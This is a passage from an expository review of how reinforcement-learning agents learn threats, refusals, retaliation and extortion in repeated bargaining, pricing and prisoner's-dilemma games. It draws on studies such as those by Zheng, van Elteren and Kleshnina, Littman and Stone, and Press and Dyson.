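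Zheng and colleagues let each pair play 100 million rounds before measuring the outcome, and averaged the results over 100 pairs for each setting. When α was small and γ large, nearly all offers and thresholds were 0.5. They then compared four settings in more detail, with agents choosing at random 10 percent of the time.

| Learning rate α | Discount factor γ | Where play settles |
|---|---|---|
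| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly offers and thresholds of 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Offers and thresholds of 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Thresholds and offers keep shifting, mainly between 0.3 and 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Thresholds of 0.3, with almost random offers |

The earlier inequality for repeated refusal helps explain the role of the discount factor γ. If one failed round is enough to raise the offer permanently from 0.3 to 0.5, refusing is worthwhile only when γ exceeds 0.6. Zheng and colleagues find that even and low splits are about equally common at γ = 0.6 and α = 0.12. With a low offer of 0.4, the inequality requires γ above 0.8. Fairness in their simulations also needs a higher discount factor in that case, along with a lower learning rate. The match is rough because the inequality assumes fixed roles and an immediate concession, but it suggests that these learners respond to much the same incentives as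 players who calculate.

The size of the low offer matters for the same reason. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, nearly all choices are fair when the low offer is 0.1. About 80 percent are fair when it is 0.25, and fair and low choices are about equally common when it is 0.45. A responder who refuses 0.45 gives up a lot and can gain only 0.05 per round. The size of the generous offer has almost no effect, because proposers soon abandon it.

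### The moment when a threat succeeds or fails

Learning happens in two stages. Over roughly the first 60,000 rounds, players abandon combinations of offer and threshold that produce no deal, along with overgenerous offers and the thresholds that require them. Three combinations remain: an offer and threshold of 0.5, an offer and threshold of 0.3, and an offer of 0.5 to a responder who would have accepted 0.3. In the second stage, the last combination disappears because the proposer learns that the responder will accept less.

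At the low split, the responder sometimes raises its threshold to 0.5 because it estimates that future offers will be better, and the deal fails. If the proposer then raises its offer, both players start earning 0.5, and the repeated payoffs strengthen their new habits. If the proposer does not, the responder goes back to accepting 0.3, and the low split becomes just as firmly established. Zheng and colleagues call this a branching process because once both players have formed a preference, an occasional random choice hardly ever changes that preference.

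A responder can also back down when the split is already fair. While the proposer is still offering 0.5, the responder's threat to reject lower offers is working but untested. The responder therefore loses nothing at first by lowering its threshold, so nothing discourages the change. The proposer then lowers its offer to match.

A small example shows how a failed threat disappears. Suppose the responder always has that role and γ is 0.9. Accepting 0.3 for ever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. The responder initially estimates that holding out is worth 3.5, perhaps because it has sometimes seen offers rise. When it holds out and the proposer does not move, it gets nothing now and can go back to accepting in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Each failure therefore moves its estimate of holding out part of the way from its current value towards 2.7. After k failures the estimate is

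2.7 + 0.8(1 − α)ᵏ.

| Failures | Value of holding out at α = 0.1 | Value of holding out at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 3.42 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 3.17 | 2.73 |
| 9 | 3.01 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 2.98 | 2.70 |

The responder drops the threat once the estimate falls below 3, which takes ten failures at a learning rate of 0.1 but only two at 0.5. A fast learner gives up sooner because a couple of recent failures outweigh everything it learned before.

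The proposer's estimates change in the same way. If low offers have always succeeded, a proposer who keeps 0.7 per round values them at 7 and offers of 0.5 at 5. A failure followed by a switch to offering 0.5 is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so each failure moves the value of low offers towards 4.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, this proposer gives way only after sixteen failures in a row. The responder has backed down by then, even though the proposer loses more than the responder from each refusal.

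Suppose instead that the proposer has had less success with low offers and values them at only 5.5. It then gives way after seven failures, while the responder would take ten. The side whose estimate reaches its turning point first gives way, and an estimate built on more past success takes more failures to get there. This fits Zheng and colleagues' observation that the branching happens early, before either player has formed a firm preference. If the responder waits until the proposer is used to getting 0.7, it is probably too late to make the proposer give way.

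The example simplifies the paper's model, in which a failed round moves the players to a different state with its own estimates, and successful rounds can come between failed ones. It also leaves out the case where a responder happens to receive a random offer of an even split at the right moment.

### How far the Q-learning result goes

Zheng and colleagues conclude that fairness can emerge from players who pursue only their own long-run payoffs, without external factors such as reputation. Their results show that the players don't need a taste for fairness. The claim about reputation is less convincing, because the state includes the threshold that the responder chose in the previous round. The proposer can therefore see what the responder demanded even after an accepted offer, which a proposer in the ordinary game cannot, so the responder has a reputation based on the previous round.

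Responders in this study set their thresholds in advance, as they do in Mandal and colleagues' model. A pair needs tens of thousands of rounds just to learn to avoid failed deals. People in experiments play between one and a hundred rounds, so the model cannot easily describe what they learn in the laboratory, though it might describe habits they bring with them.

Zheng and colleagues point out that responders in their simulations would refuse low offers about as often as people do in experiments, with an 80 percent chance of refusal for offers below 20 percent. But once play settles, the proposer's offer almost always meets the responder's threshold, so responders rarely refuse. The 80 percent mostly reflects how often responders ended up with a threshold of 0.5.

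The result holds under several changes to the model. It is similar whether chance assigns the roles in each round or each player keeps one role throughout. In a row of 50 players who each play with two neighbours, more than 80 percent of choices are eventually fair. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* also describes a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues placed players on a two-dimensional grid. These players learn whether to raise, lower or keep their current offers and thresholds, and they end up with fairer splits than players who imitate their neighbours. Again, a low learning rate and a high discount factor generally favour fairness.

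The review, co-written by several of the same researchers, is cautious about what such agreement proves, because few behavioural experiments have directly tested whether people learn in this way, and other models of limited reasoning may produce the same patterns. It also warns that results depend on which information the modeller includes in the state. This is a serious concern for threats, since a proposer can only learn to respect a threat it can observe.

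### Neural networks that refuse

A table of estimates becomes impractical when offers can take any value or cover several issues at once, so deep reinforcement learning replaces it with a neural network. An early example is the 2020 paper *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which two networks trained against each other in a game of alternating offers. A responder in this game answers an offer and can then make one of its own.

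In the version with three issues and a discount factor of 0.95, the accepting network initially took any deal that gave it something. It began refusing such deals only after about 1,600 rounds of training. These refusals eventually won it better offers, but at first they cut both networks' rewards to the −1 penalty for failing to agree. In a simpler version, where the only possible offers were an even split and 10 percent, the second player learned to reject the first player's opening offer, and its average reward rose.

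*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes these refusals as non-credible threats and compares them with the refusals that reputation sustains in Nowak and colleagues' model. The comparison is reasonable for the effect on offers, but the networks had no record of deals with third parties. A threat is non-credible if carrying it out is against the responder's interest. In a game with several rounds, this is clear only for refusals that lead to no deal at all, because a responder who rejects one offer may still get a better one.

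The same networks also trained against programs that conceded on a fixed schedule, so it was certain which side would give way. The networks learned to wait for the better terms. They usually accepted slightly too early, because waiting past the deadline brought the full penalty, while accepting a little early lost them almost nothing. A learner can therefore stop short of its best possible threat when it would lose much more by going too far than by stopping too soon.

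The study tested one arrangement of preferences and did not systematically vary the network design. It is good evidence that agents can learn during training to refuse offers even when refusing lowers their own reward, and that better offers can follow, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen with other designs.

### When the responder gives way

More information can weaken the responder's position. In *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024), a firm and a job candidate learn to bargain over the value the candidate's employment would create. After every round, each player learns what every possible strategy would have earned against the other side's actual choice. Each then uses Follow the Regularized Leader, a method that picks the strategy with the best total over all past rounds, with a small bonus for staying at a fixed reference point.

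When the one-round game is repeated many times, play provably settles at the lowest of the first offer, the responder's first threshold and the responder's reference point. A responder who starts with a high threshold therefore gains nothing from it if the first offer is low.

Suppose the sum is 10, the first offer is 2 and the first threshold is 5, with the responder's reference point at 4. The deal fails. The responder sees that a threshold of 2 would have earned 2, and the proposer sees that an offer of 5 would have earned 5, so both switch. In the next two rounds, the proposer offers 5 to a responder who would accept 2. By the fourth round, the proposer has seen one threshold of 5 and two of 2. Offering 2 in all three rounds would have earned 16, compared with 15 for offering 5, so the proposer returns to 2 and stays there.

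Both players gave way after the failure, but only the responder's concession lasted. A threshold of 2 lets the responder accept both high and low offers, so it never regrets the lower demand. The proposer regrets a high offer as soon as it learns that the responder would have taken less. In Avrahami and colleagues' study, human proposers also saw the responder's threshold, yet most pairs moved towards an even split. Many of those responders insisted on 5 round after round, whereas this algorithm lowers the threshold after a single failure.

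Starting points matter even more when the responder can make a counter-offer in a second round. In an example from Kamp and Fish with a discount factor of 0.9, the firm bargains separately with two candidates and begins by offering each of them half. One candidate begins with a low demand and plans to offer the firm everything in the second round. The other begins by demanding almost everything and plans to offer the firm very little. If shares come in steps of 5 percent, the first candidate ends up with 5 percent and the second with 95. The two candidates are equally productive and use the same learning method.

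Bargainers might well choose such a method, since one version of it guarantees "no regret". Any shortfall in the player's average earnings, compared with the best single strategy in hindsight, shrinks toward zero over time. However, that version uses a different penalty from the one in the proofs about where play settles. No regret also doesn't imply a fair outcome, because once offers have settled at 2, accepting 2 is the best fixed reply.

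Responders also lose out in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*. Each agent has a single number, out of 10, that is both the amount it offers and the least it will accept. The agent repeatedly tries values near this number and moves towards those that earn more. When every attempt fails, an additional rule makes proposers raise the number and responders lower it. In populations consisting only of learners, the number falls to about 0.01, even if half of them start near 4.5. Offers move towards the lowest threshold in the population, and agents adjust downwards more quickly than upwards. The researchers attribute the fall to how the learning method works, so it should not count as evidence that learners in general become selfish.

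Adding agents who always offered 4.5 and refused anything less could reverse this result. These agents resemble the committed types in reputation models, but the other agents learn from dealing with them instead of having to guess who they are. When the fixed agents made up a third of the population, the learners still averaged only about 2, and around 40 percent of deals failed. When they made up 80 percent, the whole population was close to 4.5.

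Far fewer fixed agents were needed in a version where responders could leave. A responder that disliked a proposer's strategy could break off contact and connect to one of that proposer's neighbours. The wider the gap between what the responder wanted and what the proposer offered, the more likely the responder was to switch. Under these rules, a population with only 10 percent fixed agents moved towards 4.5.

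## Does frequent agreement show that the threats behind it are credible?

Even when two learning agents almost always reach a deal, their agreement is weak evidence that each has learned to respect a real threat from the other. An agent doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, so a record of agreement shows little about what either agent would do if the other broke the pattern. Researchers have to test that separately, and in one thorough test, the agents that agreed most often had the least credible rules.

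In the preprint *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, Casper van Elteren and Maria Kleshnina study bodies such as the Antarctic Treaty meetings, where a proposal passes if no country blocks it. They trained pairs of simple learning programs on a small version of this problem. They then ran an incentive audit, which checks every decision point in a learned strategy for a change that would increase the program's reward.

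### A veto that pays now and costs later

Two players take turns as proposer. The proposer makes a modest or a demanding proposal, and the responder can support it, stand aside or veto it. The proposal passes unless the responder vetoes it.

| Proposal | Proposer, if it passes | Proposer, if vetoed | Responder supports | Responder stands aside | Responder vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
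| Demanding | 1.25 | −0.05 | −0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A responder who stands aside gets 0.25 either way, because in this model a player's opinion of a proposal affects its payoff only when it takes a public position. Vetoing a demanding proposal therefore gives the responder 0.15 more than standing aside, and any loss comes later. In the ultimatum game, the responder instead loses something by refusing and hopes to gain later. The numbers below do not apply to that game, but whether learners would stick to their untested plans is a question in both.

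The game has three modes: open play, revision and punishment. In open play, the proposer can make a demanding or a modest proposal. If the responder vetoes a demanding proposal, the next round is a revision round, where the proposer can make only a modest one. A veto in that round, or a veto of a modest proposal in open play, starts punishment. During punishment, each proposal that passes has a 65 percent chance of restoring open play. After every round, the relationship continues with probability χ, and the players discount later payoffs by a factor of δ = 0.9.

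Van Elteren and Kleshnina pay particular attention to one rule. Under it, both players let each other's demanding proposals pass in open play, make only modest proposals in revision and punishment, and veto any demanding proposal during punishment. The rule is credible, in the strict sense of subgame perfection, only when χ is between about 0.22 and 0.34. At those values, relationships last only 1.3 to 1.5 rounds on average.

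The lower limit on χ comes from open play. A responder who lets a demanding proposal pass gives up 0.15 but keeps the right to make a demanding proposal in the next round, which is worth 0.75 more than a modest one. Letting the proposal pass is worthwhile when 0.75 × 0.9χ is at least 0.15, so χ must be at least 2/9.

Punishment sets the upper limit. Suppose one player makes a demanding proposal during punishment. The responder immediately gets 0.15 more by vetoing it, but letting it pass gives a 65 percent chance of returning to open play. At χ = 23/24, where relationships last 24 rounds on average, that chance is worth about 0.44. The responder does better to let the proposal pass, so the threatened veto is not credible.

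### Checking what the programs learned

The programs learned by SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), a method closely related to Q-learning. The two methods differ only in how they value the state that follows an action. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in that state, whereas SARSA uses the estimate for the action the player actually takes next, so a SARSA player's estimates take its own random choices into account. If the relationship ends, the value of the next state is zero. The learning rate α starts at 0.05 and falls as the player gains experience with an action.

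Players choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/0.25), where Q is their estimate of that action's value. An action with an estimate 0.15 higher than another's is about 1.8 times as likely to be chosen, so players still experiment when estimates are close. When the difference is 3, the action with the higher estimate is about 160,000 times as likely to be chosen, and the player hardly ever tries the other one.

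After training, van Elteren and Kleshnina turned each player's most likely action at every decision point into a fixed rule, and tested each pair of rules in two ways. The path check tests whether either player could gain by changing an action at a decision point that the pair reaches from open play by following its rules. The full incentive audit tests this at every decision point, including responses to proposals that neither player would make. If neither player can gain from a single change at any decision point, neither can gain from a longer plan of changes, so a pair that passes the full audit is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

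The players need to be audited separately. When the researchers averaged the two players' choices into one shared rule, 79.0 percent of pairs passed the audit at χ = 5/6, but only 35.3 percent passed when each player was audited separately. The average hid changes that would have benefited one player.

### More agreement, fewer credible rules

At χ = 23/24, with all estimates starting at zero, the learners agreed in 95.1 percent of the last 4,000 of two million rounds. Of the 1,000 pairs, 88.9 percent passed the path check, but only three (0.3 percent) passed the full audit.

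The starting estimates greatly affected the results. The next table compares starting estimates of zero with two positive levels, the higher of which equals the value of receiving the best possible payoff in every round. Where the two positive levels gave different results, the table shows both.

| Chance of another round | Starting estimates | Rounds with agreement | Pairs passing the full audit | Actions tried fewer than 20 times |
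|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | Zero | 75.9% | 35.3% | 0.1% |
| 5/6 | Positive | 76.0% | 37.0–37.1% | 0% |
| 11/12 | Zero | 93.4% | 11.6% | 60.8% |
| 11/12 | Positive | 76.4% | 32.1–32.7% | 0% |
| 23/24 | Zero | 95.1% | 0.3% | 70.9% |
| 23/24 | Positive | 76.6% | 38.0–39.3% | 0% |

Pairs that agreed in about three-quarters of rounds were far more likely to have credible rules than pairs that almost always agreed. The researchers calculated that players who knew the exact value of every action but still chose with the same randomness would also agree about 76 percent of the time, so the lower rate is not a sign of poor learning. Many of the disagreements are vetoes of demanding proposals that someone made by chance.

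At χ = 5/6, every pair that passed the full audit had settled on modest proposals. In these pairs, the threat to veto a demanding proposal is credible because vetoing it gives an agent a higher immediate payoff than accepting it. These pairs are therefore poor evidence that learners can acquire a threat that they would lose immediate payoff by carrying out.

The gap between the two tests also varies with the payoffs. Van Elteren and Kleshnina tried 207 combinations of χ and the gain from a veto, with starting estimates set to zero. Across the combinations with χ of at least 0.75, the share of pairs that passed the path check but failed the full audit ranged from 10.3 to 99.2 percent.

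### Why the untested parts go wrong

Most of the errors were in situations the learners rarely met. At χ = 23/24 with zero starting estimates, 94 percent of players could have gained by changing an action somewhere, but only 5.7 percent could have gained by changing one along their usual path. Punishment took up 0.1 percent of the final training rounds, compared with 3.4 percent at χ = 5/6. A player that is almost never in a punishment has few chances to learn whether its planned response is good.

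Starting the estimates at zero makes this worse. In a long relationship, the estimates for the first actions that work soon rise to several units while those for untried actions stay at zero, so the choice rule almost never selects untried actions. High starting estimates have the opposite effect because every untried action looks promising until the player tries it.

This explanation is plausible, but van Elteren and Kleshnina say that they have not isolated the effect of rare punishment from the effects of exploration and of learning rates that differ between situations. Their other results only partly support it. Longer training helped. Of 100 pairs at χ = 23/24, none passed the audit after two million rounds, 22 passed after 20 million, and 26 passed after 200 million. But about three-fifths of the pairs with positive starting estimates still failed, although they had tried every action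 many times. When the researchers instead made choices more random, the learners also tried every action, but no pair passed. That change altered behaviour as well as experience, so this test does not isolate the effect of experience either.

Learners can also lose a credible threat. The researchers started 600 pairs with the exact estimates for the credible rule described above, at three values of χ between 0.25 and 0.33, where the rule is an equilibrium. All 600 pairs stopped following the rule within 300 rounds. In 587 of them, the first change was a veto of a demanding proposal in open play.

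In such short relationships, the benefit of restraint is small and uncertain. At χ = 0.3, letting a demanding proposal pass is worth only 0.0525 more than vetoing it, and 70 percent of relationships end before the partner can return the favour. With a constant learning rate of 0.05, three such endings in a row are enough to erase the difference. Restraint at χ = 0.3 is also better than vetoing only if the partner lets demanding proposals pass at least 85 percent of the time, and players who choose nearly at random do so only 50 to 55 percent of the time.

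Credible threats are learnable in principle, but the theorem behind this claim applies to learners who are already near one and does not cover how they would get there. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove that Q-learners who start close enough to a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium, where every departure brings a definite loss, will keep to it with high probability. They also show that such equilibria can support nearly every division the folk theorem allows. Their proof requires small learning steps that keep shrinking. When van Elteren and Kleshnina cut the learning rate to a tenth and nearly eliminated random choices, 11 of 200 pairs kept the credible rule for all 8,000 rounds.

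### What happens to a threat after a dispute

Van Elteren and Kleshnina tested whether the learned threats would last once they were used. They restarted the trained pairs at χ = 23/24 in punishment, without forcing any action, and restarted copies of them in open play as a control. After 2,000 further rounds, 28.1 percent of the players restarted in punishment had changed some part of their rule for punishment, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent of the control group.

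Repeated disputes weakened the threat further. The researchers took the proposal each player would make during punishment and checked whether that player would veto it if the other side made it. After 100 disputes, 18.6 percent of players would do so, compared with 38.8 percent in the control group. Yet in both groups, proposals passed with the responder standing aside in 83.6 percent of rounds, so the change was not visible from outcomes alone.

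Only weak evidence suggests that the players were learning that their vetoes did not benefit them, much as the Q-learning responder described earlier drops a threat after repeated failures. After one dispute, players dropped the veto of a demanding proposal in 22 percent of cases where dropping it benefited them and 17 percent where it did not. The decline in vetoes also largely disappears with positive starting estimates, where one dispute changed the share of players prescribing a veto by only 0.06 percentage points. Much of the decline may therefore come from the players' lack of practice at punishment when the dispute began.

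### Punishments that both sides would rather abandon

The audit tests whether one player would gain by changing only its own behaviour. A punishment can pass that test and still be doubtful if it hurts both players, because they then share a reason to call it off. Game theorists call such a joint change of plan renegotiation. In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed that a convincing set of strategies should never lead to a punishment when another part of it would leave both players better off.

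The repeated ultimatum game has an example of each kind. In the strategies described at the start, the proposer offers 5, the responder refuses anything less, and a responder who ever accepts less gets offers of 1 from then on. The low offers are safe from renegotiation because the proposer keeps 9 and doesn't want to return to an even split. The refusal is less secure because, if the proposer offers 4, both players would be better off if the responder accepted and they went back to 5 in the next round. A proposer who expects this can offer 4 every time.

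In van Elteren and Kleshnina's game, two players who follow the credible rule average 0.75 per round in open play and 0.425 in punishment, so both would like punishment to end. A threat can stay credible in long relationships if the players take different roles. One player keeps making demanding proposals during punishment and would veto any from the other player, who makes modest proposals and lets the demanding ones pass. The player who holds the threat then loses nothing during punishment, and the researchers found that this pair of rules is credible whenever χ is above about 0.34. Depending on the setting, up to 52.2 percent of trained pairs had the main features of this arrangement. At χ = 23/24, 75 of the 1,000 pairs did, but none of them passed the full audit, because other parts of their rules were faulty.

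Van Elteren and Kleshnina describe a related weakness that requires only one player to deviate. In this version, the players alternate roles indefinitely. A proposal with demand x gives the proposer x and takes x from the responder, and a responder who vetoes loses c. The threat is that after any departure from the agreed demand, both players will make only empty proposals, which are worth nothing to either side.

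A responder who keeps to the agreement loses x now, gains x in the next round as proposer, and so on, for a discounted total of −x/(1 + δ). A responder who vetoes loses c now and gets zero in every later round. The responder therefore accepts any demand x up to c(1 + δ). With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the threat could support demands of up to 0.9, compared with 0.5 if the responder ignored future rounds.

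Now suppose that punishment has begun and the proposer can choose any demand. A demand of 0.5 leaves the responder no worse off than a veto would, and punishment continues either way, so the responder does not veto it. The proposer gets 0.5 instead of nothing and has no reason to make the empty proposal. Because the proposer can lower its demand in this way, the threat that supported the larger demand is no longer credible.

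The threat works again if players can propose only the agreed demand or the empty proposal, or if they are fined at least 0.5 for proposing anything else. It also works if every real proposal must demand more than 0.5. Without such rules, players can still agree on proposals of 0.5 in every round, but they lose the larger demands.

### Retaliation among pricing programs

Economists have studied learned retaliation longer in markets than in bargaining. Two sellers earn more if both keep prices high than if they compete, but either can gain temporarily by undercutting the other. High prices can last if each expects a cut to start a price war. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs in a simulated market settled on high prices, retaliated when one cut its price, and then usually returned to high prices.

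Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, treat the programs' retaliation as a simple penal code, an idea from an older theory by Dilip Abreu. They describe this as an assumption based on experiments, not a proven result. A simple penal code has one plan for normal play and one punishment plan for each player. When one player alone departs from the current plan, even if that plan is their own punishment, play moves to the start of that player's punishment plan. The code is credible if, at every step, no player can gain more by departing than they would lose from the punishment that follows.

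They also prove that a program that enforces such a code must behave measurably differently after its rival departs from the plan. On a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap, the difference must be at least

(1 − δ) × (loss from punishment)/(range of payoffs in one round).

At δ = 0.95, a punishment that lowers the rival's payoff by the full range of one round's payoffs requires a difference of only 0.05. The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty proportional to this difference from the program's reward during training, and it greatly reduced collusion in simulations. If the difference is zero, there is no punishment. A nonzero difference shows that the program reacts to a price cut, but the reaction may not be credible, or even harmful enough to deter anyone.

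A price war after a price cut does not by itself show deterrence. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examines whether the learned response makes price cuts unprofitable, and whether the return to high prices is part of the strategy or a by-product of the programs' limited memory. It notes that other researchers have obtained high prices from programs that cannot punish. It also cites an experiment that paired programs from separate training sessions and switched learning off. On average, the programs returned to competitive prices, which the experimenters attributed to each program having adapted too closely to its original opponent. Such a threat works against one familiar partner but would do little to deter unfamiliar ones.

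Starting estimates complicate the results in this field too. Calvano and colleagues treat the high prices that result from optimistic starting estimates as spurious, whereas in van Elteren and Kleshnina's game, high starting estimates made credible rules more common. In either setting, it is safest to try several starting estimates before deciding what the agents have learned.

Newer learning methods may find retaliatory strategies sooner. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that neural-network programs learned them faster than Q-learning programs did, though only in some runs.

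### How unequal firms divide the gains

Retaliation can keep prices high, but it does not determine how firms divide the gains. Two identical firms can split the gains equally, but firms with different costs have reason to bargain over the split. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, studied this with pairs of Q-learning programs that chose how much to produce. The market price was 91 minus total output. Unit costs ranged from 19 for both firms to 1 for one and 37 for the other, and the researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of costs.

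The firms held total output to around 40, compared with 48 under competition. With equal costs, their combined profit was about 1,275, close to the maximum of 1,296 and well above the competitive level of 1,152. Programs that could not remember the previous round, and so could not retaliate, ended up close to the competitive outcome.

Martin and colleagues also tested whether a firm would have profited from deviating. They made one firm switch for a single round to the output that would earn it most, then followed both firms for 40 rounds. In more than 60 percent of the simulations, neither firm would have gained. This is good evidence that retaliation often deterred the firms, but the test is closer to the path check than to the full audit, because they did not test whether the retaliating firm would have done better by not retaliating.

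The division of profits came closest to equal relative gains, a principle Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf proposed in 1979. Under this principle, each firm's profit should be the same multiple of what it would earn if they failed to agree. The predicted division therefore depends on what happens after a disagreement. Suppose the firms' costs are 10 and 28. If they would compete, they would earn 1,089 and 225, and an agreement can raise both profits by 11 percent, to about 1,206 and 249. If each firm would instead face a rival producing as much as it can, they would earn 324 and 81. The predicted split is then four to one, or about 1,144 and 286, which is better for the higher-cost firm.

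Across all the cost combinations, the version based on the rival's maximum output predicted total profits most accurately, and an equal split of profits predicted them much less accurately than either version. So the firm with the stronger position in a disagreement kept the larger share, as bargaining theory predicts. But the gains from collusion shrank as the firms became more unequal. With costs of 1 and 37, their combined profit was about 1,800, no higher than under competition.

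## Can one agent train another to give in to threats?

The learning programs described so far adjust to each other's behaviour, but none of them plans for the other side's learning. An agent that does can gain a great deal. Suppose a responder always rejects offers below 9 out of 10, while the proposer learns by trial and error. Every offer below 9 earns the proposer nothing and an offer of 9 earns it 1, so it eventually learns to offer 9. If instead the proposer always offers 1 and the responder is the one learning, the responder learns to accept 1. In both cases, the agent that doesn't adapt gets 9 of the 10 without announcing a threat.

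### Leaders and followers

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, call these two kinds of agent leaders and followers. A follower, such as a Q-learning program, looks for the best reply to the other side's behaviour as if its own actions could not change that behaviour. A leader chooses its behaviour knowing that the follower will adapt. They had in mind US auctions of radio spectrum, where bidders may not negotiate openly but can use their bids to threaten retaliation.

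They tested two leader strategies. Bully always plays the same action, the one that pays it best once the follower has adapted. Godfather picks a pair of actions that gives each player more than that player could guarantee alone. It plays its own part of the pair in the first round and after every round in which the other player played theirs. Otherwise it punishes the other player by playing whatever most limits the payoff that player can get.

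The game of chicken shows how Bully works. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Yields | Insists |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Insists | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Bully always insists, so the follower gets 1.5 by yielding and 1 by insisting, and it learns to yield. Littman and Stone's learners acted at random in 10 percent of rounds, so they insisted by accident in about 5 percent. Bully should therefore average 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375, and it did in the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds.

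The next table adds the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so in a single round a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

| Follower | Bully, chicken | Godfather, chicken | Bully, prisoner's dilemma | Godfather, prisoner's dilemma |
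|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner without memory | 3.375 | 2.849 | 1.202 | 1.383 |
| Q-learner that remembers its last action | 3.374 | 2.948 | 1.198 | 2.947 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. It punishes a defection one round later, so only a learner that remembers what it did can connect the two. At the discount factor of 0.9 that Littman and Stone used, cooperating forever is worth 30 to the learner. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, so the threat works, but only narrowly.

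A learner without memory mostly fails to learn this, so Godfather gets a much lower payoff against it. Littman and Stone point out that an agent might therefore gain by convincing a leader that it is too limited to be worth threatening. This would not help against Bully, because Bully's follower only has to notice which action currently has the higher payoff.

Leaders do badly when they misjudge their opponent. In chicken, two Bullies would never back down and would get 1 each, while two Godfathers would cooperate and get 3 each.

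### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Bully gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma because constant defection gives the follower no reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that do provide a reason and still take most of the gains. With the payoffs above, an extortion strategy forces the long-run average payoffs to satisfy

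extortioner's payoff − 1 = χ × (other player's payoff − 1).

The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 3, the extortioner's gain over the mutual defection payoff is three times the other player's.

The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. It subtracts 1 from each player's payoff in that round, then subtracts three times the other player's result from its own. To get its probability of cooperating next, it starts from 1 if it just cooperated or 0 if it just defected, and adds 1/26 of this difference.

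| Last round | Gap | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | +7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Over many rounds, the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so these shifts must average to zero. The gaps must then also average to zero, which is the equation above. This holds whatever the other player does, and Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory does not help that player escape this constraint.

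The other player can still affect how much there is to share. If they cooperate at random at a fixed rate, the averages are as follows.

| Other player cooperates | Extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's payoff | Other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the time | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A player who only tries to raise their own payoff learns to cooperate fully with an extortioner, even though this gives the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would. In Press and Dyson's simulations, learners that improved in small steps always ended up cooperating fully, although the paper does not prove that they must.

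A player who realises that the extortioner could change strategy can also defect until the terms improve. Press and Dyson say that the game then becomes an ultimatum game. At χ = 3 the other player receives a quarter of the joint gain, like a responder offered 2.5 out of 10. By refusing, that player loses 0.91 per round and the extortioner loses 2.73. If enough refusals would bring an even 3 each, the earlier inequality for repeated refusal shows that, at δ = 0.9, refusing is worthwhile only if it takes at most seven rounds to work. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy, refusing will not improve the terms.

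An extortioner cannot demand an unlimited share either. As χ grows, the extortioner's best possible payoff approaches 4.33 and the other player's approaches 1, so the other player has almost no reason to cooperate.

Extortion also fails between extortioners. If each player insists on three times the other's gain, both gains must be zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) explains that as extortion spreads by copying, extortioners meet each other more often, which limits how far it can spread. Extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, as they would if some agents were always proposers and others always responders. Within a single population, *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that related but generous strategies, which forgive defections, take over in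 all but the smallest groups.

### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program. The instructions did not say whether the opponent was a person. The program had four versions, each either extortionate or generous, and all four made full cooperation the most profitable reply.

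The extortioners earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs. Participants cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against extortioners and 67.7 percent against generous programs. The stronger extortioner (χ = 3) earned 19.2 cents per round, while the strongly generous program earned 23.7. The extortioner would have earned about 37 cents per round if its partners had always cooperated.

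Participants punished the extortioner by cooperating less, which also reduced their own earnings. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that cooperating 10 percent less against the stronger extortioner cost a participant 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the participants facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program. Slow learning is unlikely to explain the difference, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

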